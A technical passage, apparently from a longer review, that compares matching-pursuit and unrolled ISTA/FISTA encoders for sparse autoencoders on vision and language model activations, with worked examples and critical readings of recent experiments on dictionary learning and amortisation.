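For $(1, 1)$, the squared error falls from 2 to 0.04 and then to 0.0144. Each step reduces the squared error by the square of its coefficient, so a step may leave the error unchanged but can't increase it.

Both derivations assume atoms of length 1. In the experiments on vision models, however, the team only required that no atom be longer than 1, and *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the reference implementation does not enforce unit length during training. If the selected atom has length $\rho$, a fraction $1 - \rho^2$ of its score remains after the subtraction. At a length of 0.9, 19 per cent remains, so the encoder may select the same latent again. The squared error still falls by $(2 - \rho^2)\,c_t^2$, so the second property also holds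 for shorter atoms.

The third property is that, as the number of steps increases, the reconstruction converges to the weighted sum of atoms closest to the input. If the atoms span the whole space, that sum is the input itself. Costa and colleagues take this result from Mallat and Zhang, whose proof uses the absolute-value rule. With the signed rule, the residual can stall, as both examples showed. It cannot stall if every residual has a positive inner product with at least one atom, which is easier to achieve with a large dictionary than with three atoms.

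None of these properties shows whether the code is right. A dictionary of random directions that spans the space would satisfy the convergence theorem just as well as the true features. Costa and colleagues cite one recovery result, by Peotta and Vandergheynst (2007). Matching pursuit can find the active components of a highly coherent dictionary if the strong overlaps stay within small groups of atoms, whereas one-pass recovery is guaranteed only when all overlaps are small. Both results assume a known dictionary, but an SAE has to learn its dictionary.

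### Tied weights and stopping rules

MP-SAE uses the same atoms to score latents and to reconstruct the activation, so it has no separate encoder matrix. It therefore has about half as many parameters as an SAE with separate encoder and decoder matrices of the same size. Sharing the atoms also means that each subtraction removes exactly what the selected latent will contribute to the reconstruction. During training, gradients reach the atoms through the coefficients and the successive subtractions, but not through the selection, because a tiny change to an atom usually doesn't change which latent is selected.

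The Kempner Institute's *Matching Pursuit SAE (MpSAE)*, a documentation page for the software library Overcomplete, describes the simplest version, which runs the same number of steps for every input. The library can hide randomly chosen atoms at each step of training, so that the encoder has to use others. For latents that barely fire in a batch, the page also strongly recommends an extra loss term that rewards their atoms for pointing towards the residual. A related class in the library runs orthogonal matching pursuit and refits the coefficients by non-negative least squares, so no activation falls below zero. According to the Kempner Institute, the refit often improves reconstruction over plain matching pursuit.

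Other versions stop early, which lets complicated inputs use more latents than simple ones, much as BatchTopK does. *From Flat to Hierarchical* ran the encoder on a synthetic concept tree until the residual was shorter than 0.05 or the set of active latents stopped changing. The second condition prevents an endless loop on inputs that the dictionary cannot reconstruct. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* describes similar rules in SAELens, another SAE library. That encoder stops when the residual falls below a threshold, when it selects a latent it has already used, or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. On activations from the language model Gemma-2-2b, a threshold of 50 and a maximum of 300 steps gave an average of about 85 active latents.

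The rule about repeated selections matters because selecting a latent a second time can improve the coefficients, even though it adds no new active latent. In the three-dimensional example with the absolute-value rule, the encoder starts to correct its mistake when it selects latent 3 for the second time. An encoder that stops at that repeated selection keeps the mistake. A version with a fixed number of steps would continue, but it would use some steps on latents that are already active.

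### Conditional orthogonality

The team designed MP-SAE with a particular pattern of overlap in mind. Suppose that concepts form a hierarchy and that $\ell(i)$ is the level of concept $i$. A dictionary is conditionally orthogonal if

$$d_i^\top d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j).$$

Concepts on different levels are orthogonal, while concepts on the same level may overlap by any amount. This definition follows work by Park and colleagues, who found that parent and child concepts in language models tended to occupy orthogonal subspaces. For instance, the atoms for "bird" and "fish" could point in similar directions while both being orthogonal to the atom for "animal". The "bird" atom would then hold only what distinguishes birds from animals in general. The linear representation hypothesis, by contrast, requires small overlaps between all pairs of concepts.

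Matching pursuit handles this pattern well if at most one concept per level is active. For example, an input might contain "animal" at strength 1 and "bird" at strength 0.5, where "animal" overlaps with "plant" by 0.8 and "bird" overlaps with "fish" by 0.9. The scores are then 1 for "animal", 0.8 for "plant", 0.5 for "bird" and 0.45 for "fish". TopK with $k = 2$ keeps "animal" and "plant". Matching pursuit selects "animal" first, which lowers the score for "plant" to zero and leaves the scores for "bird" and "fish" unchanged. It then selects "bird" at its true strength of 0.5, which lowers the score for "fish" to zero.

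The same reasoning works for any number of levels. An atom's score is its overlap with the active concept on its level, multiplied by that concept's strength, so the correct atom always has the highest score on its level. Subtracting that atom's contribution clears its level and leaves the others unchanged. The encoder therefore finds the exact code in one step per active level.

This fails when several concepts on the same level are active together. The input $d_1 + d_2$, for which the encoder chose the atom that lay between the two correct ones, is an example if all three atoms belong to one level. The synthetic concept tree does not test this case because its concepts on the same level exclude one another. *From Flat to Hierarchical* acknowledges that the assumption behind MP-SAE may suit flat, entangled or categorical structures poorly. In a flat dictionary, all atoms share a single level,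 so conditional orthogonality places no restriction on them.

The team also uses the term for what the encoder does during inference, where it expects successive selections to be nearly orthogonal. The algorithm encourages this without ensuring it. Once the residual is orthogonal to the selected atom, another atom whose overlap with it is $g$ can score at most

$$\sqrt{1 - g^2}\;\|r^{(t)}\|.$$

The encoder suppresses near-copies of the last selected atom much more than moderately similar atoms. An overlap of 0.6 with that atom reduces the highest possible score by only a fifth, while an overlap of 0.95 reduces it by more than two thirds. In the table above, the encoder selected $d_2$ directly after $d_3$ despite an overlap of about 0.6.

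### From whole digits to pen strokes

Costa and colleagues first tested MP-SAE on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The SAE decomposes the images themselves, so a person can view its atoms as pictures. With 1,000 atoms, MP-SAE reconstructed the images better than ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK encoders at every sparsity level they tried. With 10 active latents, MP-SAE kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the other encoders levelled off.

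In the dictionaries with 1,000 atoms and 10 active latents, the atoms that MP-SAE used most often looked like short pen strokes, as did those of every other encoder except ReLU, whose atoms looked like whole digits. Ranking the atoms by average activation instead of frequency made little difference for the one-pass encoders, but for MP-SAE it brought up a different set of atoms, which resembled clean, idealised digits.

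The encoder tended to select these digit-like atoms in its first steps and add strokes later. For one image of a zero with an extra stroke inside it, the first two atoms recovered the overall shape and later ones refined the outline. The ReLU encoder never recovered the inner stroke. TopK and related encoders built both the zero and the stroke from many small parts.

Costa and colleagues interpret this progression as a sign of hierarchy, but some of it follows from the algorithm. A coefficient can never exceed the length of the current residual, and the residual shrinks, so early selections tend to have larger activations whatever the data. The algorithm does not require early atoms to look like whole digits, so their resemblance to digits is more informative. Even so, a digit prototype followed by corrections is a convenient way to compress an image, and MNIST has no list of true features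 for checking whether it is also the right way to describe one.

### Reconstruction on vision models

For its larger test, *From Flat to Hierarchical* trained SAEs on the final-layer activations of four image models: SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT. Each dictionary had 25 times as many atoms as the activations had dimensions. Training made 50 passes over ImageNet-1K, which has roughly 1.3 million images. DINOv2 splits each image into about 261 tokens, and the appendix gives its training total as 16.9 billion tokens. The main text says 25 billion, which is inconsistent with these figures.

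MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the one-pass SAEs at comparable sparsity on all four models. The team trained one SAE for each combination of model and sparsity level, so the variation between runs is unknown. Still, chance is unlikely to explain a result that held on all four models.

The better reconstruction is harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues had argued that one-pass SAEs miss some features because no linear map can read them from the activation. After its first step, MP-SAE works on a residual that depends nonlinearly on the input, so it could in principle reach such features. The MP-SAE team calls its reconstruction results indirect evidence that it does. But an encoder that selects each atom for its effect on the error should reduce that error whether or not the atoms correspond to features. On $d_1 + d_2$, the matching-pursuit encoder reconstructed the input far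 better than a one-pass encoder but selected the wrong feature.

The team also measured how varied the combinations of active latents were. It collected the codes of many inputs as the rows of a matrix $Z$ and computed the effective rank of $Z^\top Z$:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \tilde\lambda_i \log \tilde\lambda_i\Big),$$

where the $\tilde\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues, scaled so that they sum to 1. If $n$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the result is $n$, and if a few patterns dominate, it is small. For MP-SAE the effective rank rose steadily as the number of active latents increased. For the other SAEs it soon levelled off, which suggests that they kept reusing similar combinations. The team interprets the rise as a sign that MP-SAE discovers modular structure in the activations. Greater variety is compatible with that reading, but also with an encoder that uses its later steps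 to clean up small errors that differ from input to input.

### Overlapping atoms, separate selections

If MP-SAE resolves overlaps during inference, its dictionary should be able to afford more of them. The team tested this with the Babel function, which Tropp introduced in 2004. For atoms of length 1, it is

$$\mu_1(r) = \max_{|S| = r}\; \max_{j \notin S}\; \sum_{i \in S} |d_i^\top d_j|.$$

$\mu_1(r)$ is the largest total overlap between one atom and any $r$ others. For $r = 1$, this is the largest overlap between any two atoms. For larger $r$, it can also be large when one atom overlaps moderately with many others. In the three-atom example in the plane, $\mu_1(1) = 0.8$, the overlap between $d_1$ and $d_3$, and $\mu_1(2) = 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$ because $d_3$ also overlaps with $d_2$ by 0.6.

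On MNIST, MP-SAE had a more coherent dictionary than any of the one-pass SAEs, but the atoms it selected for a given image overlapped less than theirs. Among the one-pass SAEs, ReLU had both the most coherent dictionary and the most coherent selections, and TopK had the least coherent of both. MP-SAE differed from the one-pass SAEs in the same way on the four vision models. Consistent with this, histograms of the overlaps between pairs of atoms had a sharp peak at zero for the standard SAEs and were broader for MP-SAE.

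A trained MP-SAE contains atoms that would interfere if they were active together, but its encoder mostly avoids activating them together. This is good evidence that the suppression works as intended. It also fits the later analysis by Costa and Tolooshams, in which overlap matters only between latents that fire on the same input.

The atoms may overlap because the true features do, as in the conditionally orthogonal case, or because the dictionary contains several slightly different versions of one feature, from which the encoder selects the best fit. Either would raise the dictionary's Babel score and keep the score of the selected atoms low, so only data with known features can distinguish them.

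### Changing the number of steps after training

Because the error cannot increase from one step to the next, a user can run a trained MP-SAE for more or fewer steps than in training. In tests on DINOv2 activations, with SAEs trained at several sparsity levels, the error of MP-SAE fell continuously as the number of active latents rose. The error of ReLU SAEs levelled off once they had used every latent with a positive score, since they had no more to add. TopK SAEs often became worse when $k$ went well above its training value.

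The team explains the damage to TopK by saying that its decoder specialises in sums of exactly $k$ atoms. The example of $2d_3$ shows how the damage can arise. Raising $k$ from 1 to 2 makes TopK add latent 1 at its full score, whereas matching pursuit would add it at zero.

This flexibility is useful because nobody knows how many features a given activation contains. A user can set a target error and run the encoder until it reaches that target. However, the extra latents may not be features of the activation, because the guarantee covers only the error.

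### Latents shared by images and text

CLIP maps images and captions into one space, where an image should lie close to its description. Yet SAEs trained on this space tend to learn separate latents for images and text. *From Flat to Hierarchical* examines whether MP-SAE does the same, using SAEs trained on about 100,000 images and 500,000 captions from COCO, with five active latents per input. It computes a modality score for each latent, defined as the average activation on images divided by the sum of the average activations on images and on text. A latent that fires only for images scores 1, and one that fires only for text scores 0.

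Scores for the standard SAEs clustered near 0 and 1, while MP-SAE's were spread much more evenly, with many latents in the middle. Results were similar for SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2, three other models that combine images and text. The dataset has five captions per image, so the team scaled down the text activations to compensate. Normalising each modality separately gave the same overall pattern.

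The team hypothesises that the first steps account for whatever marks an input as an image or a caption, leaving a residual that contains mostly shared content. In its example, a picture of a zebra and the words "a zebra in the savannah" would activate different latents at first and a common "zebra" latent later. This would be a useful form of explaining away, because removing one cause would reveal another.

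A middling score is weaker evidence than the illustration suggests. It means that a latent is about as active on images as on captions, but the latent may respond to different content in each. A latent that fires on zebra pictures and on captions about trains could score 0.5, and so could one that corrects small errors in any input. Checking whether the latents agree on matched image-caption pairs would test the hypothesis more directly.

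### Preliminary results on a language model

The team focused on vision and put its language results, which it calls preliminary, in an appendix. The language experiments used a four-layer model with about a million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The SAEs decomposed the activations after the second layer. Their dictionaries had four times as many atoms as the activations had dimensions, and the training target was 100 active latents per token.

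To vary the sparsity, the team kept only the $k$ largest activations in each code. As $k$ increased, the ReLU SAE's error fell and then levelled off. The TopK SAE's error fell until $k$ reached 100 and then rose sharply, while MP-SAE's error kept falling beyond 100. This continued decrease appeared only after enough training; at earlier checkpoints, MP-SAE's error levelled off much like the ReLU SAE's. That plateau is consistent with the guarantee, which rules out an increase in error but does not ensure a further decrease.

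As in the vision models, the Babel scores showed that MP-SAE had a more coherent dictionary but less coherent selections. The effective rank behaved differently than it had in the vision models. It rose with the number of active latents, peaked and then declined, which the team attributes to growing redundancy among the latents. So on this model, additional steps eventually stopped producing more varied combinations, even though they continued to reduce the error.

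*From Flat to Hierarchical* presents MP-SAE as a tool for testing whether an encoder built for hierarchical and nonlinear features reveals anything that standard SAEs miss, rather than as a "superior" SAE. Its language experiments measure reconstruction, overlap and variety, but they don't test whether MP-SAE's latents correspond more closely to the concepts that the language model uses.

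## How do unrolled ISTA encoders make latents compete, and what have tests of them found?

Matching pursuit selects one latent at a time, whereas the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) adjusts every latent a little at each step. Suppression therefore builds gradually, and later steps can reverse an early mistake. An unrolled encoder runs a fixed number of these steps as successive layers of a network.

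### A gradient step and a threshold

ISTA looks for the code that minimises

$$F(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $x$ is the activation without its offset and the factor of one half only tidies the derivative. The first term is smooth, and its gradient is $-D^\top(x - Dz)$, which is minus the scores of the atoms on the residual. A gradient step of size $\eta$ therefore adds a fraction of those scores to the code:

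$$v = z + \eta\, D^\top (x - Dz).$$

The penalty has a kink at zero, so ISTA handles it separately. For each latent, it picks the value $u$ that minimises $\frac{1}{2\eta}(u - v_i)^2 + \lambda |u|$. The first term keeps $u$ close to $v_i$ and the second keeps it small. If activations cannot be negative, as in most SAEs, the minimum is at $u = \max(v_i - \eta\lambda,\, 0)$. This operation, called soft thresholding, subtracts $\eta\lambda$ from every value and sets negative results to zero.

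Combining the two operations and collecting the terms in $z$ gives

$$z^{(t+1)} = \text{ReLU}\big((I - \eta D^\top D)\, z^{(t)} + \eta D^\top x - \eta\lambda\big).$$

Latents compete through the matrix $I - \eta D^\top D$. With atoms of length 1, its diagonal entries are $1 - \eta$, so each latent keeps part of its previous activation. The entry for two different latents $i$ and $j$ is $-\eta\, d_i^\top d_j$, so an active latent pushes down overlapping latents in proportion to the overlap and to its own activation.

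Starting from an empty code, the first step is

$$z^{(1)} = \text{ReLU}(\eta D^\top x - \eta\lambda),$$

which is a one-pass ReLU encoder with tied weights, scaled by $\eta$, and the same negative bias for every latent. Each later step adds the same input term again, together with the influence of the current code. An ordinary ReLU SAE resembles ISTA stopped after one step, except that training has tuned its weights to make that single step as useful as possible.

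### Ninety steps to silence two latents

The input $2d_3$ from the three-atom example shows how slowly this competition can work. The atoms are $d_1 = (1,0)$, $d_2 = (0,1)$ and $d_3 = (0.8, 0.6)$, and only feature 3 is present. ISTA is sure to converge if $\eta$ is no larger than one divided by the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix. That eigenvalue is 2 here, so the step size can be 0.5. With a penalty of 0.1, the code develops as follows:

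| Step | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Length of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.745 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.364 | 0.248 | 1.44 | 0.12 |
| 90 | 0.044 | 0.008 | 1.84 | 0.12 |
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 1.89 | 0.11 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.10 |

Latent 2 reaches zero at step 92 and latent 1 at step 96. The iterations converge to the correct code, except that the penalty keeps latent 3 at 1.9 instead of 2.

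The residual barely changes during this process because the first step already reconstructs most of the input, though with the wrong mixture of latents. Since $0.8d_1 + 0.6d_2 = d_3$, the encoder can replace 0.8 units of activation on latent 1 and 0.6 on latent 2 with one unit on latent 3 without affecting the reconstruction. This exchange reduces the penalty by only $0.4\lambda$, so each step lowers latent 1 by about 0.008 and latent 2 by 0.006, while raising latent 3 by 0.01.

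Without a penalty, the exchange would never begin, because the first step would give $(0.8, 0.6, 1)$, which reconstructs $2d_3$ exactly and leaves no residual to correct. Subtracting what the code has explained is therefore not always enough to remove a false latent. When several latents share the explanation, the encoder also needs something that favors using fewer of them. Doubling the penalty roughly halves the number of steps, but it also lowers the final activation of latent 3 to 1.8.

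Overlap slows ISTA even when the atoms are linearly independent, so the latents that most need to compete take the most steps to settle. For two atoms with overlap $g$, the Gram matrix has eigenvalues $1 + g$ and $1 - g$. The larger one limits the step size, and the smaller one governs how quickly the encoder converges on how much of the input to attribute to each atom. At the largest safe step size, each step multiplies the error in that split by $2g/(1+g)$. Halving the error takes between two and three steps at an overlap of 0.6, but about 27 at an overlap of 0.95.

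### Momentum, learned steps and two relatives

FISTA, which Beck and Teboulle published in 2009, speeds up the same search with momentum. Before each gradient step, it moves the code further along the direction of its last change:

$$q^{(t)} = z^{(t)} + \beta_t\,(z^{(t)} - z^{(t-1)}).$$

It then applies the gradient step and the threshold to $q^{(t)}$. The weight $\beta_t$ starts at zero and approaches 1, so small steps in the same direction add up. On $2d_3$ with the same step size and penalty, both false latents reach zero at step 25. The gap between the objective and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as $1/t^2$, compared with $1/t$ for ISTA. FISTA has no weights of its own to train, because the dictionary and the penalty determine its computation.

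LISTA gives up that property to save steps. Gregor and LeCun kept the form of the ISTA update but let training choose the matrices and thresholds in each layer:

$$z^{(t+1)} = S_{\theta_t}\big(W_t\, z^{(t)} + B_t\, x\big),$$

where $S_{\theta_t}$ is soft thresholding with a separate threshold for each latent. Setting $W_t = I - \eta D^\top D$, $B_t = \eta D^\top$ and every threshold to $\eta\lambda$ recovers ISTA. Training can instead learn larger corrections in directions where ISTA creeps. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, cite Gregor and LeCun's finding that 10 to 20 layers match the solutions FISTA reaches in more than 100 iterations.

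The saving has two drawbacks. First, a free matrix $W_t$ has one entry for every pair of latents, so a dictionary of 16,384 atoms needs 268 million entries in each layer. ISTA avoids storing such a matrix by computing the residual and then scoring it against the atoms. Second, LISTA is amortised again. Its layers reflect the inputs seen in training, so it may not produce a good code for an unusual combination of features.

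The locally competitive algorithm of Rozell and colleagues reaches the same kind of solution through a model of neurons. Each latent has an internal state $u_i$, and only the part of the state above the threshold counts as its activation:

$$\tau\,\dot{u}_i = d_i^\top x - u_i - \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i^\top d_j)\, z_j, \qquad z_i = \max(u_i - \lambda,\, 0).$$

The input drives each latent's state up, the state decays at a rate set by $\tau$, and active neighbours inhibit it according to how much they overlap with it. A latent below threshold exerts no inhibition but keeps its state, so it can become active quickly if a competitor weakens. Once the dynamics settle, the activations minimise the same objective as ISTA.

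Top-k LISTA replaces the soft threshold with the TopK SAE's rule of keeping only the $k$ largest values after each update. The user sets the number of active latents directly, and no penalty shrinks the values that are kept. On the input $2d_3$ with $k = 2$, a TopK SAE kept latent 1 at its full score of 1.6. Top-k LISTA with ISTA's matrices also keeps latent 1 at first, but later steps shrink its activation towards zero as latent 3 reconstructs more of the input.

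### Suppression that later steps can undo

Matching pursuit needed only one step for $2d_3$, but it never lowered an activation it had set too high. An ISTA encoder recomputes all activations at every step. A latent that has dropped to zero still receives the input term each time, so it becomes active again if its competitors' activations fall enough.

In the three-dimensional example, where $d_3$ overlaps each of the other atoms by 0.6, ISTA gets closer to the correct code for the input $d_1 + d_2$ than matching pursuit with the signed rule, which stayed at $(0.28, 0.28, 1.2)$. With a penalty of 0.1, ISTA's first code is $(0.45, 0.45, 0.55)$, so latent 3 again has the largest activation. The other two latents then suppress it, and the code settles at about $(0.86, 0.86, 0.07)$. More steps do not remove the small false activation of latent 3. It is proportional to the penalty, so a weaker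 penalty reduces it but makes the search slower.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues make a similar comparison for two atoms that are both present and have overlap $\rho$. Matching pursuit gives the stronger latent its own coefficient plus $\rho$ times the weaker one's. FISTA adjusts the two coefficients together. The team says it reaches the correct values, though the penalty leaves each too low by $\lambda/(1+\rho)$ if both latents stay active.

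Neither method helps if the objective is lower for the wrong code. In the plane, the ambiguous input $(1, 1)$ can be written as $d_1 + d_2$, with a total activation of 2, or as $0.25d_2 + 1.25d_3$, with a total of 1.5, so the L1 penalty is lower for the second code. ISTA converges to $(0, 0.19, 1.19)$, which is the exact minimum of $F$ but uses the same wrong pair that matching pursuit selects. Whether the minimum of $F$ is the true code depends on the dictionary and on how many features are active together.

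### Better inference with the right dictionary

A fair test of inference has to separate it from dictionary learning, so O'Neill and colleagues compared four ways of producing codes: a standard SAE encoder, a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a feedforward network with hidden layers), sparse coding, and inference-time optimisation on a dictionary that an SAE had already learned. Their sparse coding takes repeated gradient steps on the L1-penalised error, so it is closely related to ISTA.

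The synthetic data came from codes with a fixed number of nonzero entries, drawn from a normal distribution and multiplied by a known dictionary. This allowed three kinds of test. In the first, the codes were known and the encoder only had to learn to predict them. This is the test in which the MLP beat the standard encoder. In the second, the dictionary was known and the methods only had to find codes that reconstructed the input. In the third, both were unknown, as in ordinary SAE training. All the tests kept the atoms at length 1, because a method could otherwise evade the penalty by lengthening its atoms and shrinking its coefficients.

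O'Neill and colleagues conclude that stronger inference recovers sparse codes substantially better with little additional computation. They also report that more expressive encoders produced more interpretable features on GPT-2 activations. But the encoder they single out for that result is the MLP, which makes one pass and never compares the input with a reconstruction, so the result supports more capable encoders in general and is only indirect evidence that competition between latents helps.

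A small experiment by Barin-Pacela and colleagues gives a reason to distinguish encoders with extra learned layers from those that run a new search for each input. They added a layer of 256 units to an SAE encoder and trained it on three features in two dimensions. In training, feature 2 appeared together with feature 1 or with feature 3, but features 1 and 3 never appeared together. The larger encoder recovered the combinations from training almost perfectly, but when features 1 and 3 appeared together in the test, it represented them using those same combinations. A search that starts afresh for each input has no learned bias toward the training combinations, although it still depends on a suitable dictionary.

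Theory also suggests that nonlinear inference in general can do better than linear inference. Ignoring constant factors, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that recovering 100 active features out of a million takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method, but about 20,000 with a linear one. Transformer activations often have around 4,000 dimensions, between the two figures. In the team's synthetic tests, recovery began to succeed at about twice as many dimensions as the nonlinear formula gives, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

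### Does FISTA rescue an SAE's dictionary?

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then asked what limits SAEs when they aren't given the dictionary. They generated feature strengths between 0 and 1, with $k$ features active at a time, and used a random matrix to map them to fewer dimensions, without adding noise. A typical setting had 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions.

The downstream task was to decide whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. A method that had learned to recognise feature 1 by the features that appeared with it in training would therefore fail.

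They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and matching-pursuit SAEs with the same optimiser settings and dictionary size. They compared these with FISTA on the true dictionary and with DL-FISTA, which learns a dictionary by alternating between FISTA codes and dictionary updates. They compared LISTA's properties with those of the other algorithms but reported no experimental results for it. The main measure was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), computed here between latents' activations and the strengths of their matched features, so it depends on both the dictionary and the encoder.

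With the true dictionary, FISTA reached an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and 0.83 on new ones at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. A classifier trained on its codes was about 97 per cent accurate on new combinations, so the activations did contain the information. With 100 features, DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training samples to 0.98 with 1,000. As the training data grew, the ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, while the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. More dimensions per feature helped the SAEs too, but they still levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5.

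To find whether the encoder or the dictionary was the weak part, the team kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, starting from zero in one version and from the SAE's own code in another. With enough iterations the two versions gave the same answer, as expected for a convex objective, which has no separate local minima. The team reports that neither version improved recovery meaningfully. The SAE encoders and both versions of FISTA reached MCCs of roughly 0.15 to 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for DL-FISTA with its own dictionary.

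The learned atoms also pointed to the same cause. With 100 features, DL-FISTA's atoms had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true directions, whereas most of the SAEs levelled off at lower values. Replacing the lengths of the SAE atoms with the true lengths made no difference, so the error was in their directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that dictionary learning is the bottleneck. The earlier abstract of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* in the conference proceedings instead attributes most of the error to the amortisation gap.

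### Why the bottleneck is harder to place

Several details in the same experiments weaken that conclusion, most clearly the results for the TopK SAE. With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, and about 90 per cent of them were close to a true feature. Before any further dictionary learning, FISTA on this dictionary had an MCC of 0.87 on new combinations. In the test of training-set size, the MCC of the TopK encoder's own codes levelled off at less than half of that. The two MCCs come from different tests, but they suggest that this SAE had a good dictionary and a poor encoder.

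TopK's choice of latents fits that reading. It activated the right number of latents, but only about half of them corresponded to features that were present. The appendix also describes the FISTA versions as consistently better than the SAEs' own encoders, especially on new combinations. This is hard to reconcile with the main text's claim that swapping encoders brings no meaningful gain.

The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had a more basic problem, which was that they had hardly learned sparse codes. With 100 features, they activated about 90 per cent of their latents, although only 10 features were present. Their training penalty was 0.0001, a thousandth of the penalty in FISTA. The team varied FISTA's penalty to check that this mismatch did not explain the result. The best setting improved the MCC on some of the SAE dictionaries, from 0.25 to 0.4 with 5,000 features, but the scores remained far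 below those of FISTA on the true dictionary. However, this check changed only how FISTA searched for codes after the dictionaries had been trained. A dictionary trained with such a small sparsity penalty may be bad for that reason alone, and better tuning of the SAE might have helped more than any change of encoder.

The larger experiments were short of data. They used 5,000 training samples with 10 active features each, so with 5,000 features, each feature appeared in only ten samples on average. At that size, neither SAEs nor DL-FISTA learned the true directions, and their cosine similarities to them were between about 0.2 and 0.35. Only 3 per cent of TopK's activations matched a feature that was present, even though it had the right number of active latents. DL-FISTA improved so much with more samples in the smaller problem that its failure here may be weak evidence of how it would perform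 when trained on billions of tokens.

More importantly, poor codes during training may have produced the bad dictionaries, and swapping in a better encoder after training cannot test that. DL-FISTA, which used codes from iterative search for every dictionary update, learned better atoms when it had enough samples. But it also used a different learning procedure, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the codes. When DL-FISTA started from the TopK SAE's dictionary, the MCC rose from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds. It took about 50 rounds to reach the same level from a random dictionary.

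This also reconciles the experiments with those of O'Neill and colleagues. Stronger inference recovers codes that a one-pass encoder misses when the true dictionary is available, but if the dictionary contains the wrong directions, even the best code is a combination of them.

A swapped encoder may also change little because it selects mostly the same latents. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes SAEs in which each latent reads only a few coordinates of the activation. With seven coordinates per latent, it compares the trained encoder with a version of orthogonal matching pursuit that selects all its latents at once and then refits their coefficients. About 82 per cent of the selected latents were the same, and the relative reconstruction error improved by 0.024. Because this version selects latents in a single pass, the small gain measures the value of better coefficients but not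 the effect of competition on which latents fire.

### Results on language-model activations

For language models, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers to label text, for example by topic, profession or review sentiment, using DL-FISTA codes, TopK SAE codes or the raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents, accuracy averaged over eight datasets was 95.79 per cent for DL-FISTA, 94.63 per cent for the SAE and 95.62 per cent for the raw activations. DL-FISTA beat the SAE on every dataset, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points.

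On the smaller Pythia-70M, DL-FISTA beat the other two by less than 0.2 points, about the size of the variation between runs. The team trained that SAE on only 50,000 tokens, while the Gemma Scope SAEs used billions, so it doesn't represent one-pass encoders well.

These tests show that the codes retain useful information about the text, but not that single latents match single concepts, because the classifier can combine many latents. The tests also change the training method and the encoder together. The text datasets do not hold out combinations of concepts, so they cannot be used to repeat the synthetic test of new combinations.

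Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, reach a more favourable conclusion about iterative inference. They tracked four defects of SAEs during training: absorption, dead latents (which almost never fire), dense latents (which fire on too many inputs) and feature splitting (in which several latents share one concept). Stronger sparsity usually made several of these worse at once. They attribute the defects to the shared encoder, which must use a single mapping for all inputs, and report that the defects became much milder when they relied on it less.

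An unsigned summary of the paper on the website Paper Notes, *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, describes the intervention. The semi-amortised version starts from the SAE's code and applies a few ISTA steps to it, while the non-amortised version solves each input from scratch. Both keep the SAE's dictionary, and Sun and colleagues adjusted the penalty so that the share of active latents stayed the same. The summary lists these results for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B:

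| Model and SAE | Encoder | Normalised error | Dead latents | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | One pass | 1.499 | 0.307 | 0.225 |
| Pythia, TopK | One pass plus ISTA | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.134 |
| Pythia, LocA-SAE | Grouped one pass | 0.427 | 0.000 | 0.055 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | One pass | 0.341 | 0.102 | 0.923 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | One pass plus ISTA | 0.236 | 0.086 | 0.000 |

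These figures are second-hand, and the Pythia baseline looks broken. Under the usual normalisation, always predicting the mean activation gives an error of 1, and the TopK encoder's error was higher than that. Refinement would improve such a poor encoder in almost any respect, so the comparison is weak evidence about its effect on a well-trained one.

Gemma's baseline error is less strange, but the fall in absorption from 0.923 to zero needs an explanation. If the atom for commas has absorbed the general punctuation direction, that atom can account for a comma by itself, and an L1 penalty gives the encoder no reason to activate the punctuation latent as well. Changing the inference while keeping this atom should leave the absorption in place. The drop could mean that much of what the metric counted came from encoder error rather than a defect in the dictionary, but the summary does not include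 a breakdown that would settle this.

More iterations also did not steadily reduce absorption. For a BatchTopK SAE, the summary gives a normalised error of 0.477 after five ISTA steps and 0.046 after fifty, while the absorption rate rose slightly from 0.110 to 0.121. In examples like $2d_3$, strongly overlapping latents have barely begun to separate after five steps, so if slow competition were the main remedy for absorption, the later steps should have reduced it further.

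Searching separately for every input is expensive, so Sun and colleagues propose a compromise, the Local Amortized SAE (LocA-SAE). It groups latents by how varied the inputs are on which they fire. For each latent $j$, the method scales those inputs to length 1, averages them to get $\mu_j$, and computes the angular variance

$$\text{AVar}_j = 1 - \|\mu_j\|_2.$$

The result is close to 0 if a latent fires on activations that all point the same way, and close to 1 if their directions cancel out. Sun and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the latent responds to several unrelated things. This is only a rough guide, because a latent for a single concept may fire in very different contexts.

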